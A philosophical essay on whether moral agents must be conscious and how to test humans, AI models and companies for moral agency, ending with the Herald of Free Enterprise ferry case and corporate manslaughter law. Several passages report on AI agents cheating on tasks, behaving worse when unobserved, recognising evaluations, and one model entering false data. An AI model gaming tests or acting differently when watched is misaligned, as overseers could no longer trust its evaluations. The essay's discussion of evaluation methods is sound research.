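Even if a robot without consciousness could be a full moral agent, there might be jobs we shouldn't give it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, rejects the view she calls *Indifference*, that we never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a nonconscious one for making a moral decision. She gives two cases in her thesis. In the first, a mechanic must decide whether to move Mel's car up the repair queue so that she can get home to her sick cat. In the second, a commander must decide whether to send Eleanor, a soldier, on an operation that could kill her. Assuming equal competence, Semler thinks consciousness matters for the commander but not for the mechanic.

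This is partly because a nonconscious commander couldn't share the soldiers' feeling of being in it together, or feel guilty about sending Eleanor to her death without good reason. Similarly, after an oil spill a company can pay compensation and review its safety procedures, but people may also want someone to feel bad about it. Semler would accept a nonconscious doctor for a one-off screening, but thinks patients might reasonably want more from a doctor who treats them for years.

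Her other reason is that she assumes nonconscious agents have no welfare or rights, so they could wrong us but we couldn't wrong them. She would therefore never allow them on juries, because jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers and should be subject to the same kind of judgment. A jury as a group isn't conscious either, but she thinks it is enough that its members are.

The commander's case is less clear than it looks. Years of war might leave a human commander unable to feel guilt, though he still weighs every soldier's life as carefully as before. If feeling guilty is part of the job, he should step down too, but many soldiers might not want him to. Semler could answer that the commander still has his own life to lose, but that reason for preferring him to a machine does not depend on guilt.

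Her assumption that nonconscious agents have no rights also has the strange consequence, which she accepts, that we would be permitted to punish them for wrongs they didn't commit. Yet a full moral agent is supposed to be one others can *fairly* praise and blame, and it is hard to see how blame could be fair to an agent if nothing could be unfair to it. Semler could say that blaming an innocent robot would be a mistake about what it did but not an injustice to it. But anyone who thinks fairness requires more than getting the facts right has a reason to hold that full moral agents must also be moral patients. If Semler is right that moral patients must be conscious, full moral agents would then have to be conscious after all.

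## Testing people and machines for the conditions

Moral agents may have to be conscious, but nobody can look inside a care robot and see whether it feels anything. The other conditions are mostly easier to investigate, because an agent that lacks one of them should behave differently in some situation from one that has it. Finding that situation is difficult, and so is ruling out other explanations for what the agent does in it.

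### What would count against each condition

| Condition | Observation that would count against it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Being open to moral evaluation (inward reading) | It calls an act wrong when others do it, but never when it does the same thing itself | It is making excuses, as people do |
| Following moral rules | Its verdict changes when only the wording of the case changes | The first wording was ambiguous |
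| Potential to follow different rules (responsiveness) | Its verdict stays the same when a morally relevant fact changes | It noticed the change but thought another fact mattered more |
| Being moved by morality | It behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching | It can be moved by morality, but another motive was stronger |
| Suitable history | Records show that somebody secretly chose its values and left it unable to give them up | The records describe what its makers intended, not what they achieved |
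| Consciousness | It lacks a feature that a leading theory of consciousness requires | The theory is false |

The third column is there because the conditions require capacities, and a single failure doesn't show that an agent lacks one. A nurse who overlooks a patient's distress at the end of a double shift hasn't lost the ability to notice it, so testers need to see how an agent behaves across many versions of a case.

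Passing a test can be weak evidence too. Suppose a sincere agent keeps a rule 98% of the time when watched and 95% of the time when it thinks it is alone, while a strategic agent keeps it 98% of the time when watched but only 40% when it thinks it is alone. Then an agent that keeps the rule while watched gives us no reason to think it sincere, but each time we see it keep the rule when it thinks it is alone, the odds that it is sincere are multiplied by 95/40, or about 2.4. Ten such observations would multiply the odds by more than 5,000, but only if each was a fresh test rather than a repeat.

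The test for consciousness is the least useful, because theories of consciousness disagree. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that Butlin and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from several theories and concluded that current AI systems don't appear to be conscious, though future ones might satisfy some of the indicators. A model's reports of its feelings don't help much, since it learned to write from text by people who had feelings. In one survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25% that one would exist by 2034.

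### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

Psychologists use the *moral/conventional task* to test whether people can tell moral norms from conventional ones, an ability Semler expects of any agent with moral concepts. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) used a version with eight stories about school. In the four moral stories, a child hits another, knocks another over, smashes the school piano or takes somebody's bag. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the tester asks whether the act was OK, how bad it was on a scale of 1 to 10, why it was bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it.

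Most people think a teacher's permission can make talking acceptable, but not hitting. Levy (2013) writes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three reliably draw this distinction.

James Blair predicted that psychopaths would not distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class. He thought that signs of distress normally inhibit human aggression, much as a submissive posture stops some animals from attacking, and that children need this mechanism to learn that hurting people is wrong whatever the rules say. In 1995 he asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals whether breaking each kind of rule would be acceptable with permission. The psychopaths did fail to distinguish the two kinds. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable even with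 permission, as if talking in class were as wrong as hitting. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did.

Blair suggested that the men wanted to look reformed to improve their chances of release. If so, they had some idea of what a good answer looked like, and the task partly measured what they wanted the tester to believe. Psychopaths may instead regard all rules as moral, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually conclude from the study.

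Dolan and Fullam tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offenders' institutions in North West England. They divided the boys by psychopathy score into high (45), medium (31) and low (39) groups. Under ordinary rules the three groups distinguished the two kinds of transgression equally well, although the high scorers thought both kinds more acceptable than the low scorers did. When the teacher gave permission, the high scorers drew less of a distinction than the medium group. If psychopathy steadily eroded the distinction, the high scorers should have differed most clearly from the low scorers instead. All the boys also met the criteria for conduct disorder, so even the low scorers weren't ordinary teenagers.

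In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to look reformed by telling 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules. Nobody could then make a good impression by condemning everything. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified the wrong acts. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

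Levy objects that the new format changed the question. Blair had asked the men what they themselves thought, whereas Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked them what most people think. An anthropologist can know which acts a society calls wrong without agreeing about any of them. Telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and those with the emotional traits of psychopathy still did somewhat worse. Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to impress anyone. The prediction is worth testing, but it is hard to see how a study could remove prisoners' reasons to impress people.

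The task also has a problem that would affect any agent, which is that permission sometimes matters even where a rule is moral. Boxers, for example, can permit people to punch them. Someone who thinks that God's commands make acts wrong may also believe that God could permit anything. She would give unusual answers because of her moral theory, not because she lacked moral concepts.

Another method is to vary the cases. In the usual trolley-style dilemma, where killing one person would save several, someone who chooses to kill may care a lot about the people saved or very little about the person killed. Researchers can separate these motives by adding cases in which killing would bring too little benefit, or in which a moral norm requires action instead of forbidding it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using this method, reports mixed findings on whether people with higher psychopathy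 scores are less sensitive to consequences, but a very robust finding that they are less sensitive to moral norms. The reduced sensitivity to norms suggests that the capacity is weakened rather than missing, though many of the participants were online workers who may differ a good deal from Blair's patients.

### When children become moral agents

Nailer places the start of basic moral agency at about 18 months and flexible moral agency at about three and a half years. He worked out which mental ability each grade requires, then asked when children acquire it.

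Nailer argues that the kind of desire basic agency involves, such as wanting someone to stop being sad, requires what the psychologist Josef Perner calls *secondary representation*, roughly the ability to keep in mind a situation other than the one in front of you. The evidence that this ability develops at about 18 months comes from pretend play and the mirror test. A child who talks into a banana can treat it as a telephone while knowing that it is a banana. In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks the child's face, and a child who touches her own face instead of the glass has recognised herself.

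Flexible agency requires *metarepresentation*, the ability to think about a representation as a representation, which includes seeing that a belief may be false. Nailer relies here on tests of self-control and of *theory of mind*, the understanding of what others think. In a well-known theory of mind test, children hear a story in which Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to another while he is out playing. Young children say that Maxi will look where the chocolate is now, while older ones realise that he will look where he left it.

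Nailer is tentative about both ages. Children reach the two stages at different ages, autism or late language can delay them, and psychologists still dispute whether these tests measure what he needs them to. He thinks a few other species may reach the first stage but that only humans reach the second.

None of these tests is about morality. A child could recognise herself in a mirror and have no good will towards anyone, so the ages are best read as the earliest at which each grade is possible, if Nailer is right about what each grade requires. Children can also distinguish wrongs like hitting from wrongs like talking in class slightly before the age at which he thinks moral reasons can guide them. Both can be true if classifying acts is easier than justifying one's own, but then the age at which a child seems to become a moral agent depends partly on which test we use.

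An answer that is good evidence about a child can also be poor evidence about a machine. A four-year-old who says that Maxi will look in the first cupboard has probably worked it out, but a language model may have been trained on the story hundreds of times.

### Moral Turing Tests

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a *Moral Turing Test*, in which the conversation is only about morality. The machine passes if questioners identify it no more often than they would by guessing.

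They saw that a machine might fail this test by being better than people. Conversation also favors agents that can put their reasons into words, although on some moral theories actions matter more. They therefore described a comparative version. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of real conduct, one by a person and one by a machine, with identifying details removed, and says which agent acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the person. They noticed that a machine could pass by behaving no worse than people usually do, even though we may want machines to do better.

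If the care robot passed the comparative test against a human carer, we would know that its conduct looked no worse than hers over the period described, which would be useful to a nursing home. But we would not know why it behaved that way, since a shopkeeper who is honest only for the sake of business would also pass the test against one who is honest on principle.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that no version of the moral Turing test is the right standard. The test measures imitation, so a machine can pass it by deception, and its good answers may hide poor reasoning. They propose *verification* instead: engineers should design systems whose reasoning others can inspect and whose reasoning reliably determines what they do. They are right about imitation, but their alternative is difficult to apply to a language model, since nobody wrote its reasoning down in a form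 that an inspector could read.

Aharoni, who had led the 2012 study of offenders, ran a modified Moral Turing Test in 2024. A representative sample of 299 American adults compared pairs of explanations of why various acts were wrong, without knowing that a person had written one and GPT-4 the other. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. When told that a computer had written one of each pair, the participants identified which one more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, possibly because its answers were too good, but it would have done very well on a comparative one.

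GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models have done well in a harder comparison. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, quotes the philosopher Joshua May as saying that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. He thinks a model can "perform well but not understand". In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly worry that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments. Matching them was once difficult enough to be interesting, but it is much less informative about a system that was trained on most of the judgments people have published.

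### The roadmap for moral competence

May and other philosophers joined Julia Haas and other researchers at Google DeepMind to write a roadmap for better tests, published in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that we usually infer competence from performance in people, an inference that is much less safe for language models.

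The first difficulty, which the roadmap calls the *facsimile problem*, is that it is hard to know whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing what people have written about similar ones. The roadmap proposes using cases that the model is unlikely to have seen and that invite the wrong association. One example involves artificial insemination within a family. A model that was matching patterns might condemn it as incest, whereas one that was reasoning about the case would notice that nobody had had sex with a relative.

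A model's answers can also depend on how a question is asked. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap mentions models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers should therefore repeat each case with different wording and in different formats.

A second difficulty is *moral multidimensionality*, meaning that many considerations interact and a detail can matter in one case but not in another. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning her surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The roadmap recommends building cases with replaceable parts, some relevant and some not, so that testers can change one part at a time.

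The third difficulty is *pluralism*, which has two versions. First, moral norms differ between cultures, so a tester in one country may mark a reasonable answer as a mistake. Haas and her co-authors suggest that this may need an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Second, a single model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have none of its own. The second version matters more for moral agency, because an agent with no standpoint isn't following a moral rule.

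An agent can argue for several standpoints and still have a view of its own. A philosophy lecturer can defend utilitarianism on Tuesday and attack it on Thursday, but her students would expect her to mark their essays the same way on both days. We could test a model for this kind of consistency by asking it to argue for a view and then giving it an unrelated task in which that view would make a difference. If its conduct followed whatever it had last argued, that would be good evidence that it had no view of its own.

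May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take a similar position on two capacities that John Rawls required of persons, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They want researchers to track how close AI systems come to having these capacities, which they say must persist, since Rawls thought of people as exercising them over a whole life. Short, separate conversations can't show that a system's capacities persist, however many are held.

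### Changing one detail at a time

Several studies have used the roadmap's method of varying details, and their results seem to conflict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised most tests for using prepackaged cases in which the moral features are obvious. They scored models on how well they identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, connected them to moral reasons, reached a coherent judgment, and recognised when they needed more information. The models generally did better than people without training in ethics on standard cases, but several did significantly worse than those people on new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details.

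Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added an emotional but unrelated story, irrelevant details, or somebody else's chat history as a distraction. A model that can pick out what matters should list much the same features either way. The researchers compared the lists by converting each one into a vector and measuring how closely the vectors aligned, with 1 meaning they pointed in exactly the same direction. The average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the distractions changed rather little. A tiny model, included to check that the method could detect failure, sometimes scored no higher than the lists for unrelated cases.

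The distractions did often change how many features the models listed. The researchers think this reflects how finely a model divides the same content, but they admit that their measure may be too coarse to detect a real change. They pooled three answers from each model before comparing, which would hide some of the variation between answers. They also note that a model that gave the same vague list for every case would look perfectly stable.

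Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, studied what models do by putting nine of them in three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down. The researchers worded each case in five ways without changing anything that mattered, and separately set the stakes at five levels. In the support case, the extra cost ranged from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

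They then measured four things. *Stability* is how little the choice depends on wording. *Decisiveness* is how far a model is from choosing at random. *Monotonicity* is whether the rate of choosing an action moves in one direction as the stakes rise, and leaving aside a correction for chance it is

M = net change ÷ total movement.

For example, if a model recommends the plan in 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% and then 30% of runs as the price rises, its rate moves by 100 percentage points in total but ends only 60 points lower, so M = 60/100 = 0.6. The last measure, *Pareto viability*, is whether a model takes the right option once new information has led everyone involved to agree on it.

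The models did well on monotonicity, with only five of the 27 pairings of model and job scoring below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, recommended the plan in 96% of runs when it cost almost nothing extra and in 2% when it cost half the pension. But for eight of the nine models, rewording the case without changing the stakes moved the rate by more than 50 points in at least one job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the largest shift, 99 points.

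Libert and colleagues conclude that models like these have no coherent policy that could be called aligned or misaligned. They leave open whether each model has an underlying policy that wording obscures, or no policy beyond its reactions to wording. The response to price seems to favour the first possibility, at least for that job, because reactions to wording alone would be unlikely to match the harm to the customer so closely.

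It would help to know how people would do on the same test. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to an epidemic, 72% chose the cautious one if the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% did if the same outcomes were described as deaths. That is also a shift of 50 points, and nobody concluded that the participants weren't moral agents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Tversky and Kahneman chose their wording to produce an effect, while Libert and colleagues tried to avoid one. Still, only fairly extreme sensitivity to wording is evidence that an agent has no moral rule.

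Perfect stability isn't a good sign either. In another of the jobs, an agent discovers a chemical leak. Several of the smaller models made the same choice whether the leak was contained or about to poison a nature reserve and a school. They scored very well because they were consistent and still changed course when a manager settled the matter. That choice may have been right in every version, but we would also want to test responsiveness with a case in which the stakes should change the verdict.

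The two 2026 studies conflict less than they appear to, because one tested whether models could identify what matters in a case and the other tested what they decided to do. A model might reliably recognize that a customer is vulnerable but not reliably act on it, like the model that judged Dana should report the true waiting time but entered a false one when it played her.

### What cheating rates can show

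Suppose a testing company puts two AI agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat on a task, and runs each scenario many times. One agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and the other in 60%.

A difference that large would matter to anyone choosing an agent for real work. It would also be relevant to Gogoshin's view that reliable conformity is enough for responsibility, because a system that cheats in most runs doesn't conform reliably. We would learn less from it about whether either agent *follows* a rule against cheating. An agent that doesn't cheat may understand the rule, but it may also have a habit from training, expect somebody to check, or have missed the shortcut. The doctor who lied to his patients for twenty years understood the rule he was breaking, so frequent cheating doesn't prove that a model has no concept of cheating.

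An average can also hide whether a model's cheating is concentrated in one scenario. If each of the 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, a model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would average 0.8%. That pattern would suggest that the model's rule has an exception, such as "don't cheat unless the task is impossible", rather than that it lapses occasionally in any scenario. And as the puzzle about quonesty showed, a model might have an exception that none of the 25 scenarios tests.

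Low rates are also hard to measure precisely. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 300 independent runs. More runs would help, but they wouldn't show how the model behaves in a scenario nobody has written.

Testers could learn more about rule-following by changing the point of a rule while keeping its words. Suppose an agent must not look at the answers to a coding exercise, because its employer wants to know what it can do unaided. In one version, the employer has finished the assessment and only wants working code, but nobody has updated the instructions. If the agent understood the rule, it might ask whether it still applied. In another version, the agent finds a way to get the answers that the instructions don't mention, which it would not use if it understood the rule. Counting broken rules would not distinguish between the two versions.

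### When the agent recognises the test

Blair's patients knew they were taking a test, and many models can also detect when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. Classifying a situation as a test can change how a model behaves, as it did in the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

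With people, researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by not telling them they are being tested. In a 2019 study, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. The staff had no reason to suspect an experiment and could easily have kept the money. They contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet was empty and 51% of the time when it held cash. Most people expect the reverse, and fear of getting caught doesn't easily explain the difference. The result doesn't show the staff's motive, because someone may return a wallet out of concern for the owner or to avoid thinking of herself as a thief.

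A similar experiment is hard to run on a model because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Telling it that nobody is watching may itself suggest a test, since employers rarely say this. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, but a capable model may still notice small signs that the emails and customers are invented. Developers can also study what a model did in ordinary use, where there was no test to recognise, but by then any harm has been done, and the most informative cases may be rare.

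A model can suspect that it is being tested without being dishonest. Similarly, a careful driver who sees a speed camera sign knows that someone is checking her speed but doesn't change it. Testers could find out whether the suspicion affects the model's behavior by comparing runs in which it believed the scenario with runs in which it didn't. If it behaves equally well in both, its awareness of the test matters much less than people often fear.

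### What internal evidence could add

A model may not say when it suspects a test, so it would help to detect the suspicion in another way. Researchers can train a simple program to read information from a network's internal activity, such as whether the network is treating a task as a test. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

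To find out, researchers have to change the internal state and see what happens. When Li and colleagues altered the internal representation of the board in the small model trained on Othello games, its choice of moves changed, which is good evidence that the representation helped determine its moves. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations connected with being in a test and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. Nobody could do roughly this experiment on Blair's patients, who might have answered differently if they had forgotten about their release.

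The same method could help explain why the hospital agent refuses to draw a misleading chart. Suppose researchers find an internal state that appears whenever a message would give a patient a false belief. If this state causes the refusal, suppressing it should make the agent draw the chart, and producing it artificially should make the agent refuse to draw a fair one. If both happen, the agent is responding to deception and not just to suspicious wording. We couldn't learn this from the agent's explanation alone, because the agent might have composed it afterwards.

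An agent with an internal state that tracks whether a chart is honest would still be close to Pettit's pigeon, which represents triangles without trying to judge them correctly. To show that the agent treats honesty as a standard, researchers would also have to see how it responds when a colleague says the chart is fair. An agent that was trying to get the answer right would look at the chart again, and its internal state should change if the colleague had a good point but not if she merely insisted.

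## Testing groups for the conditions

Anyone who tests a group first has to work out whether a result reflects the group's judgment or only its members'. This problem doesn't arise when a colleague asks a single agent to look at a chart again. Suppose a customer writes to the heater company about a scorched wall and gets an apology, a refund and a promise to check the thermostat. The company may have a policy of taking such letters seriously. Or its policy may be to send a form letter, and one kind clerk may have ignored it, so that the customer would have got the form letter if she had written during his holiday. Conversely, every clerk may sympathise, but the rules may forbid them to admit fault.

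### Three checks

One check is whether a group's conduct persists when its members are replaced. If customers still get honest answers after the whole complaints team has left, the honesty probably didn't depend on the clerks' characters. The new clerks should differ in outlook from the old ones, because companies tend to hire people like those who left. Conduct can also persist because of something outside the group. If insurers make every heater manufacturer recall faulty products, new managers will order recalls too, but the insurers deserve the credit. Following people who move between two companies that face the same laws and competitors would help. If managers who ignored warnings at one company act on them at the other, the difference is probably due to the companies.

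Another check is to trace a decision through the group's procedures. The rules of the heater company's board could commit it to a recall that most directors oppose, because a majority had accepted each of the premises for it. The minutes and votes would then show that the procedure made the difference. But if the owner had already phoned the factory and the board recorded a vote afterwards, the decision was the owner's. People write minutes knowing that a court may read them, so the most useful cases are those in which the procedure would lead to a different decision from the one a powerful member wants.

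Finally, testers can send the group a criticism and see whether its policy changes. A refund for one customer proves little, since paying her may be the cheapest way to end the correspondence. If the company also changes the thermostat for customers who never complained, that is better evidence. Testers could send the same complaint with and without a threat of publicity, to see whether the company gives way only to protect its reputation. They could also send an unjustified complaint as well as a justified one, because a company that gives way to every complaint isn't weighing reasons.

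### What the checks are looking for

List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* gives three conditions for holding a group responsible, which Dai (2024) quotes in *Beyond Personhood*:

1. The group faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge the options morally.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

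Tracing a decision is the best way to test the second and third conditions. A group can fail the second if its members have all the evidence between them but nobody brings it together. It can fail the third if it reaches a judgment that nobody has to carry out.

In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm think that a group could reason and act in this way and still not be a moral agent. They add a requirement from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, *second-personal competence*, which is the ability to recognise that other people have the authority to make claims on you. In Darwall's best-known example, you are standing on someone's foot. You might move because it would reduce the pain in the world, or because it is her foot and she is entitled to ask you to. Only the second reason acknowledges her authority. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm turn this requirement into three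 conditions for companies, the last of which has three parts.

| Condition | What the company must make possible or be able to do | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Outsiders can resent the company itself | It is visible and fairly large, and its conduct wouldn't change dramatically if one person left |
| Address | Outsiders can start a dialogue by expressing their resentment to it | Anyone, or a representative, can use some channel, and a formal process takes complaints to those who decide |
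| Authority: valid sources | Give a complaint weight because of who is making it | It sometimes justifies decisions by what it owes people and not only by profit |
| Authority: deliberation | Consider its own conduct from the other person's side | Its discussions combine the judgments of members who can do this |
| Authority: response | Explain itself, make amends and bind itself for the future | Somebody has the authority to speak for it, and it can change its policies |

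A company that hires someone to read angry posts on social media meets the condition in the second row only if that person has to pass the posts on to the people who run the company. A company whose rules require it to always deny liability doesn't meet the condition in the last row.

Morrison and colleagues use an imaginary charity, ImpactCo, to show what their account adds. ImpactCo runs good schools in poor countries, but it has a culture of putting its own survival above everything else. When it learns that a staff member has abused pupils, it weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, and covers up the crime. ImpactCo can reason, revise its goals and keep to its decisions, but on their account it isn't a moral agent, because the children matter to it only as a threat to its mission.

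That verdict is too quick. Morrison and colleagues themselves say that a company that always cites profit may be incapable of recognising other people's authority, or may be capable of it and behaving immorally. The same is true of ImpactCo, and the two possibilities call for different responses. To tell them apart, we would have to see whether anything the children's families said could change its decisions.

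Their other example is a secret society, which fails the Attitude and Address conditions because outsiders don't know it exists and can't complain to it. But a poisoner whom nobody suspects is still a moral agent. They also accept that a state weakens companies' claim to moral agency when it blocks social media or undermines campaign groups. This would mean that a government could make a company less of a moral agent without changing the company itself. It seems better to treat channels for complaint as ways of finding out whether a group can respond to criticism. If the secret society would answer its victims properly once they found it, it already had the competence to do so while it was hidden.

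### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193.

*Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, in The Maritime Executive, recounts that the assistant boatswain was asleep in his cabin when he should have been closing the doors, but that the official inquiry put more blame on his supervisors and the company's culture. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck* that Justice Barry Sheen, who led the inquiry, named the captain, the first officer and the assistant boatswain, and also accused the owners, Townsend Thoresen, of "staggering complacency".

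The inquiry's evidence allows a rough version of each check. Earlier voyages can serve as the test of replacing the members, because the company's ships had sailed with doors open at least five times before. In one case, in 1983, an assistant boatswain on a sister ship had also fallen asleep. The same failure with a different crew suggests that one tired man wasn't the only cause.

The decision traces back to the company's standing orders, which required the captain to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless an officer reported a problem. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep and reported nothing, so under the orders the captain was to assume that the ship was ready. The orders also required the officer in charge of loading to be on the bridge before departure, at about the time he should have been checking the doors.

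Captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers mocked the idea, and one asked whether the captains also needed a light to tell them if the storekeeper was awake and sober. After the disaster, the company fitted lights to its other ships within days. It had therefore been able to act on the criticism, but it did so only under national scrutiny.

List and Pettit's first and third conditions are therefore easy to apply. Whether to let ships sail without any check on their doors was a morally significant choice, and how quickly the lights appeared shows that the company had control. It is less certain that the company met the second condition. It had the evidence in its captains' memos, and it had managers who could understand it, but it seems to have lacked a reliable way to present that evidence to the board as a question about passengers'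 lives. If "access to evidence" includes evidence that a group could easily have collected, the company met this condition too.

On the second-personal account, people could resent Townsend Thoresen, and the bereaved could address it through the press and the courts. It may have failed the Authority condition, because its managers didn't treat the captains as people who were entitled to an answer. But nothing in the company's structure stopped them from doing so, which makes it more likely that the company had the capacity and didn't use it. Its later conduct doesn't show whether it had the capacity, because the law soon left it little choice. Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British parliament, lists the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations among the results of the inquiry.

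None of this excuses the crew. List holds that members share responsibility for what a group does only if they *enacted* the decision, *authorised* it, or *designed* the organisation. The three men on the ship had enacting roles, the directors who let the standing orders remain in force had authorising ones, and whoever wrote the orders had a design role. Their responsibility doesn't excuse the company, although Bhargava and Velasquez argue that a company has an excuse if the people who brought about its act are responsible for it. If a lorry driver falls asleep at the wheel after his firm has scheduled him for twenty hours, both he and the firm are at fault.

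### One guilty director or a guilty culture

In 1990 the company, by then under new ownership and called P&O European Ferries (Dover), stood trial for manslaughter along with seven individuals. The judge had accepted that a company could commit manslaughter under English law. But he stopped the trial and directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

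The company escaped conviction because of the *identification doctrine*, which required the prosecution to find one person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" and show that this person was guilty of manslaughter. The prosecution couldn't add one manager's ignorance to another's carelessness. It also had to show that the risk would have been obvious, and experienced captains testified that it had not occurred to them. Perversely, the more complacent everyone in a company is, the harder it becomes to show that any one of them ignored an obvious danger. The doctrine also favours large companies, because their directors are further from the work, even though those companies are the most likely to be agents in their own right.

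Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 offers another way to establish a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness. A prosecutor can prove that the company's corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" here includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, in the whole company or in the part where the offence took place. The standing orders and the mocking replies to the captains would be the kind of evidence a prosecutor needs. Australian prosecutors have seldom relied on these provisions, perhaps because it is easier to prove what a director wrote in an email than what a culture encouraged.

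British law has since moved partly away from the directing-mind test. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no single manager has to be guilty. Jurors may consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged the failure. For economic crimes such as fraud, a 2023 Act made companies liable for what their senior managers do within their authority, and in its 2025 Crime and Policing Bill the government proposed extending that rule to other offences. The rule covers many more people than the directing-mind test, but it still requires one guilty person.

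The culture test is a much better test of moral agency than the identification doctrine, because it concerns the group itself. The identification doctrine would give the same result for a company that was an agent and for one that was only a name under which its director did business. But a bad culture isn't enough to make a company a moral agent. A crowd of football supporters may have a culture that encourages violence, even though it can't form judgments or revise a policy. We would still need to know whether the company could have recognised what was wrong with its culture and changed it.

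The case against the ferry company has to rest on its orders and its treatment of the captains, and it would be just as strong if the court had convicted a director. The 193 deaths and the lack of convictions do not show that the company was responsible for whatever the individuals were not. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that a terrible event doesn't produce a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to receive. List agrees that a gap in individual responsibility is not enough, since nobody would fill one by blaming a hurricane.

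### Companies that dismantle their own moral capacity

If only moral agents deserve blame, a company might try to stop being one. The essay *Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity* calls an agent *self-adjusting* if its moral capacity can change in a lasting but reversible way, it can bring about the change itself, and nothing inside it forces it to mature. A company can close its ethics committee and later reopen it, whereas growing up gives nearly all people a moral capacity that they can't remove and restore at will. One of the essay's examples is Instagram's internal research on how the app affects teenagers' mental health. If courts punish companies more severely for harms they knew about, a self-interested company will stop doing such research.

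Suppose the penalty for a certain harm is £10 million, plus £5 million if the company understood what it was doing. A company that makes itself unable to understand saves £5 million. To reverse this incentive, the essay proposes that the law impose the £10 million in either case and add £5 million for failing to maintain an appropriate moral capacity. It also proposes that companies be required, as a condition of incorporation, to have at least enough capacity to understand the duty to maintain it. List proposes more broadly that society should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible.

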